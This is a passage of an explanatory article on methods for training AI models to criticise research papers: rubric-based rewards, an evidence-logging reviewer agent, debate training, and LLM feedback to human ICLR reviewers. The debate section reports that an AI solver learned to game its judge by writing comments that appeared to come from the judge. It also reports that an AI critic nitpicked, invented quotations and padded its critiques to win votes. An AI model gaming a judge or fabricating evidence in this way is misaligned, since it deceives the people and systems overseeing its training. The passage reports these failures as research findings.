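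The rewritten criticism had to read like part of the original review, without mentioning the authors' reply. Software removed rewrites that copied the reply or were still too general. People checked 500 of the remaining rewrites and accepted 84.8 percent. The most common problem was that a rewrite made a suggestion the reply didn't clearly support.

Ma and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with a separate rubric for each weakness in each paper. GPT-5.4 wrote each rubric using good criticisms of the weakness and several attempts by the model being trained. The weaker attempts showed faults the rubric needed to guard against, such as generic advice or invented details.

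Their example concerns a paper on point clouds, which are sets of points that describe a shape. A generic rubric rewards a reviewer for noting that "additional experiments, benchmarks, or comparisons could strengthen the paper". Criticism A, "More experiments and baselines would strengthen the paper", nearly repeats this requirement. The specific rubric rewards a reviewer for noticing that the authors judged a simple experiment without any numerical measure and did not test how their method handles sharp edges, noise or missing points. It also penalises requests for baselines that nothing in the paper justifies.

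A model's output earns nothing if it breaks a strict rule, such as referring to the rebuttal. Otherwise, an AI judge scores each requirement from 1 to 5, and the reward is a weighted average of these scores after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1. A rubric for the tutoring-app paper might have these requirements:

| Requirement | Weight | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the two schools may have differed before the trial | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
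| Points out that section 3 has no scores from before the trial | 0.3 | 1 | 5 |
| Says what the authors should do about their conclusion | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0 | 0.8 |

The specific rubrics raised GPT-5.4's score for how useful the model's suggestions were from 65.2 to 77.6, while a fixed rubric had not helped. Because GPT-5.4 was also the judge in training, a separate human evaluation is more convincing. Reviewers identified 175 weaknesses in 50 recent papers without seeing the original reviews or rebuttals. Two other people then rated criticisms from ActReview and GPT-5.1 from 0 to 2 without knowing which model had written them:

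| Average rating | ActReview | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The weakness is real | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| The criticism is technically correct | 1.66 | 1.64 |
| The advice would resolve the weakness | 1.70 | 1.23 |
| The comment is useful to the author | 1.68 | 1.34 |

ActReview gave better advice on fixing a weakness than the other model did, but was no better at diagnosing one. Both models were given the type of weakness to look for, which made it easier to find. A reviewer working alone would also have to decide which weaknesses matter most.

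Specific advice can also create unnecessary work. In the same 175 cases, ActReview presented one possible fix as essential 17.1 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for GPT-5.1. An author who gets detailed instructions for a new experiment may assume the paper needs it. The training data also favours problems that authors can respond to with a definite change. B might qualify if the authors had agreed to withdraw their claim that the app caused the gain, but not if they had defended it.

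### Evidence before judgement

*ProReviewer* describes a reviewing agent that has to keep notes while it reads. At each step, it chooses a section to read or a table or equation to look up, and updates a log with three types of entry:

- claims the paper makes, which it marks as still to be verified, supported, weak or invalid;
- questions, which it marks as open, partly answered or resolved;
- notes on anything else it finds.

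The agent uses the log to decide where to look next. In one example, a paper's introduction claims that a method works well across several domains. The agent records the claim, finds that the experiments cover only one domain, and notes the gap. Software rejects any strength or weakness in the agent's final review that cites no log entry or cites one that doesn't exist.

When the researchers replaced the log with free-form reasoning, an automatic score for how well the reviews tied criticisms to the paper fell from 0.64 to 0.26 out of 1, and average quality fell from 0.57 to 0.35. The full system also did better than a reimplementation of ReviewRL built on the same small model with the same rewards, so its training alone doesn't explain the result.

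People checked 120 points from its reviews and the 172 log entries they cited. The entries supported 98.3 percent of the points, but only 87.2 percent of the entries accurately described the paper. Overall, 84.2 percent of the points passed both checks. Many of the errors came from misreading complicated tables or adding explanations that weren't in the paper. D, for example, would follow from a mistaken note that the tutoring-app paper leaves out the pupils' ages, but it would still be false.

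The researchers also tested the system on 115 papers with one planted logical error each. It reported 27 percent of the errors, compared with 21 percent for the best alternative, which used a much larger model. It logged some of the other errors but left them out of its review. Better notes therefore helped it find serious problems, but it still didn't report most of the planted errors.

A generic criticism can meet the citation requirement too. The agent could record that the tutoring-app study has only one control school, then cite that entry in support of A. The entry would be true and would support the request for more baselines, so A would pass both human checks, because neither tests whether the criticism matters.

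### Giving the work a defender and an opponent

Another way to test a claim is to reward someone for attacking it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model to act as both a solver, which answered a mathematics problem, and a critic, which argued that the answer was wrong. A weaker model then judged the answer eight times. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 points and the critic 0.25.

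The researchers also trained a solver without a critic. Its reward kept rising while its answers became less accurate, because it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. For example, it began writing comments that appeared to come from the judge. Once training was 60 percent complete, it did so almost every time.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable and the solver stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's best score on problems outside the training set was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when training used the correct answers. Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). The solver's smaller loss of accuracy late in training may matter more in practice, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

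The critic learned some good habits, such as pointing out steps that the solver had skipped. It also learned to nitpick, for instance by objecting that a problem did not specify whether its numbers were real or complex. The rewards encourage nitpicking. If the answer is right and the critic confirms it, all eight votes may go to the solver and the critic earns nothing. If a nitpick wins over one vote, the critic earns 0.125 points. The critic's instructions were to confirm correct answers, but late in training it rarely did.

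A weaker judge led to more serious problems. When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than 50 words, the critic often invented quotations from the solver or accused it of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily convinced. Giving the solver a chance to reply made the judge more reliable and improved the solver's first answers, although the replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

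In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. The judge, like the human raters in the padding trial at NeurIPS, favoured longer text. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but could leave the critic without enough room to explain a subtle mistake.

In another test, the researchers rewarded the critic based on the correct answers. It learned to recognise right and wrong solutions accurately, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. A debate can therefore fail even when the critic can recognise the error. Papers may be harder still, since a judge usually can't settle an objection by working out a single answer.

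### Feedback for human reviewers

The same ideas can help people write better reviews. For ICLR 2025, Nitya Thakkar and colleagues built a system of several language models that gave reviewers private comments on their reviews. They offered this feedback on more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews and reported the results in 2025. The system looked for three problems:

- vague comments, which it asked the reviewer to make more specific;
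- possible misunderstandings, such as a question that the paper already answered;
- unprofessional remarks.

In a review of the tutoring-app paper, it might respond to A by asking which baselines are missing and why they matter, and to D by pointing out that section 2 gives the pupils' ages.

The system did not edit any reviews, and reviewers could ignore its suggestions. It sent only feedback that passed all of its automated tests, which also used language models. These safeguards matter because a mistaken suggestion could persuade a reviewer to withdraw a good criticism.

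Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27 percent updated their reviews. They adopted more than 12,000 suggestions, and their updated reviews were about 80 words longer on average. Researchers who did not know which version they were reading judged the updated reviews more informative. Reviewers selected for feedback also had longer discussions with authors later. Because the selection was random, the feedback probably caused the longer discussions.

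The improvement in the reviews is harder to interpret. It applies to reviewers who chose to make changes, who were probably more conscientious than those who didn't. The extra 80 words may also have impressed the evaluators, as padding that added nothing did at NeurIPS, but these reviewers were responding to specific requests. The result fits the earlier experiment in which PhD students wrote better reviews after seeing which passages showed lazy thinking.

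However, a more informative critique isn't necessarily more accurate. A reviewer asked for more detail may respond with something wrong or irrelevant, and the system can't supply knowledge that neither it nor the reviewer has.

### Could these remedies turn criticism A into B?

Collecting evidence first is the most direct way to get from A (the request for more experiments and baselines) to B (the point about the two schools). An agent like ProReviewer could record the claim that the app raised scores by 8 points, look for support in section 3, and find only scores from after the trial. If it then marked the claim as weak, B would be the natural criticism to write. But it could also stop after noting that there is only one control school, and write A with a citation.

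During training, a paper-specific rubric would reward B over A if the rubric's writer had noticed the problem. The trained critic has no such rubric when it reviews a new paper, so it needs to have learned a habit that carries over, such as checking how groups compared before a trial.

Rewarding revisions could favor either A or B. A judge who liked impressive findings might reward A, because it would let the authors keep their main claim and promise larger experiments, whereas B would make them give up the claim.

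An opponent could expose A by asking which baseline would change the result. To answer well, the critic would have to mention the schools. If the judge is careless, though, the critic might do better by inventing a quotation in which the authors admit that the app's pupils were ahead from the start.

The effect of feedback on the review depends most on what the reviewer already knows. A reviewer who was worried about the schools but wrote A in a hurry could easily replace it with B. A reviewer with no specific concern might write, "More experiments and baselines would strengthen the paper, such as comparisons with two other maths apps and a printed workbook." That comment is longer and easier to act on, but it still doesn't explain why the 8-point gain might not be real.
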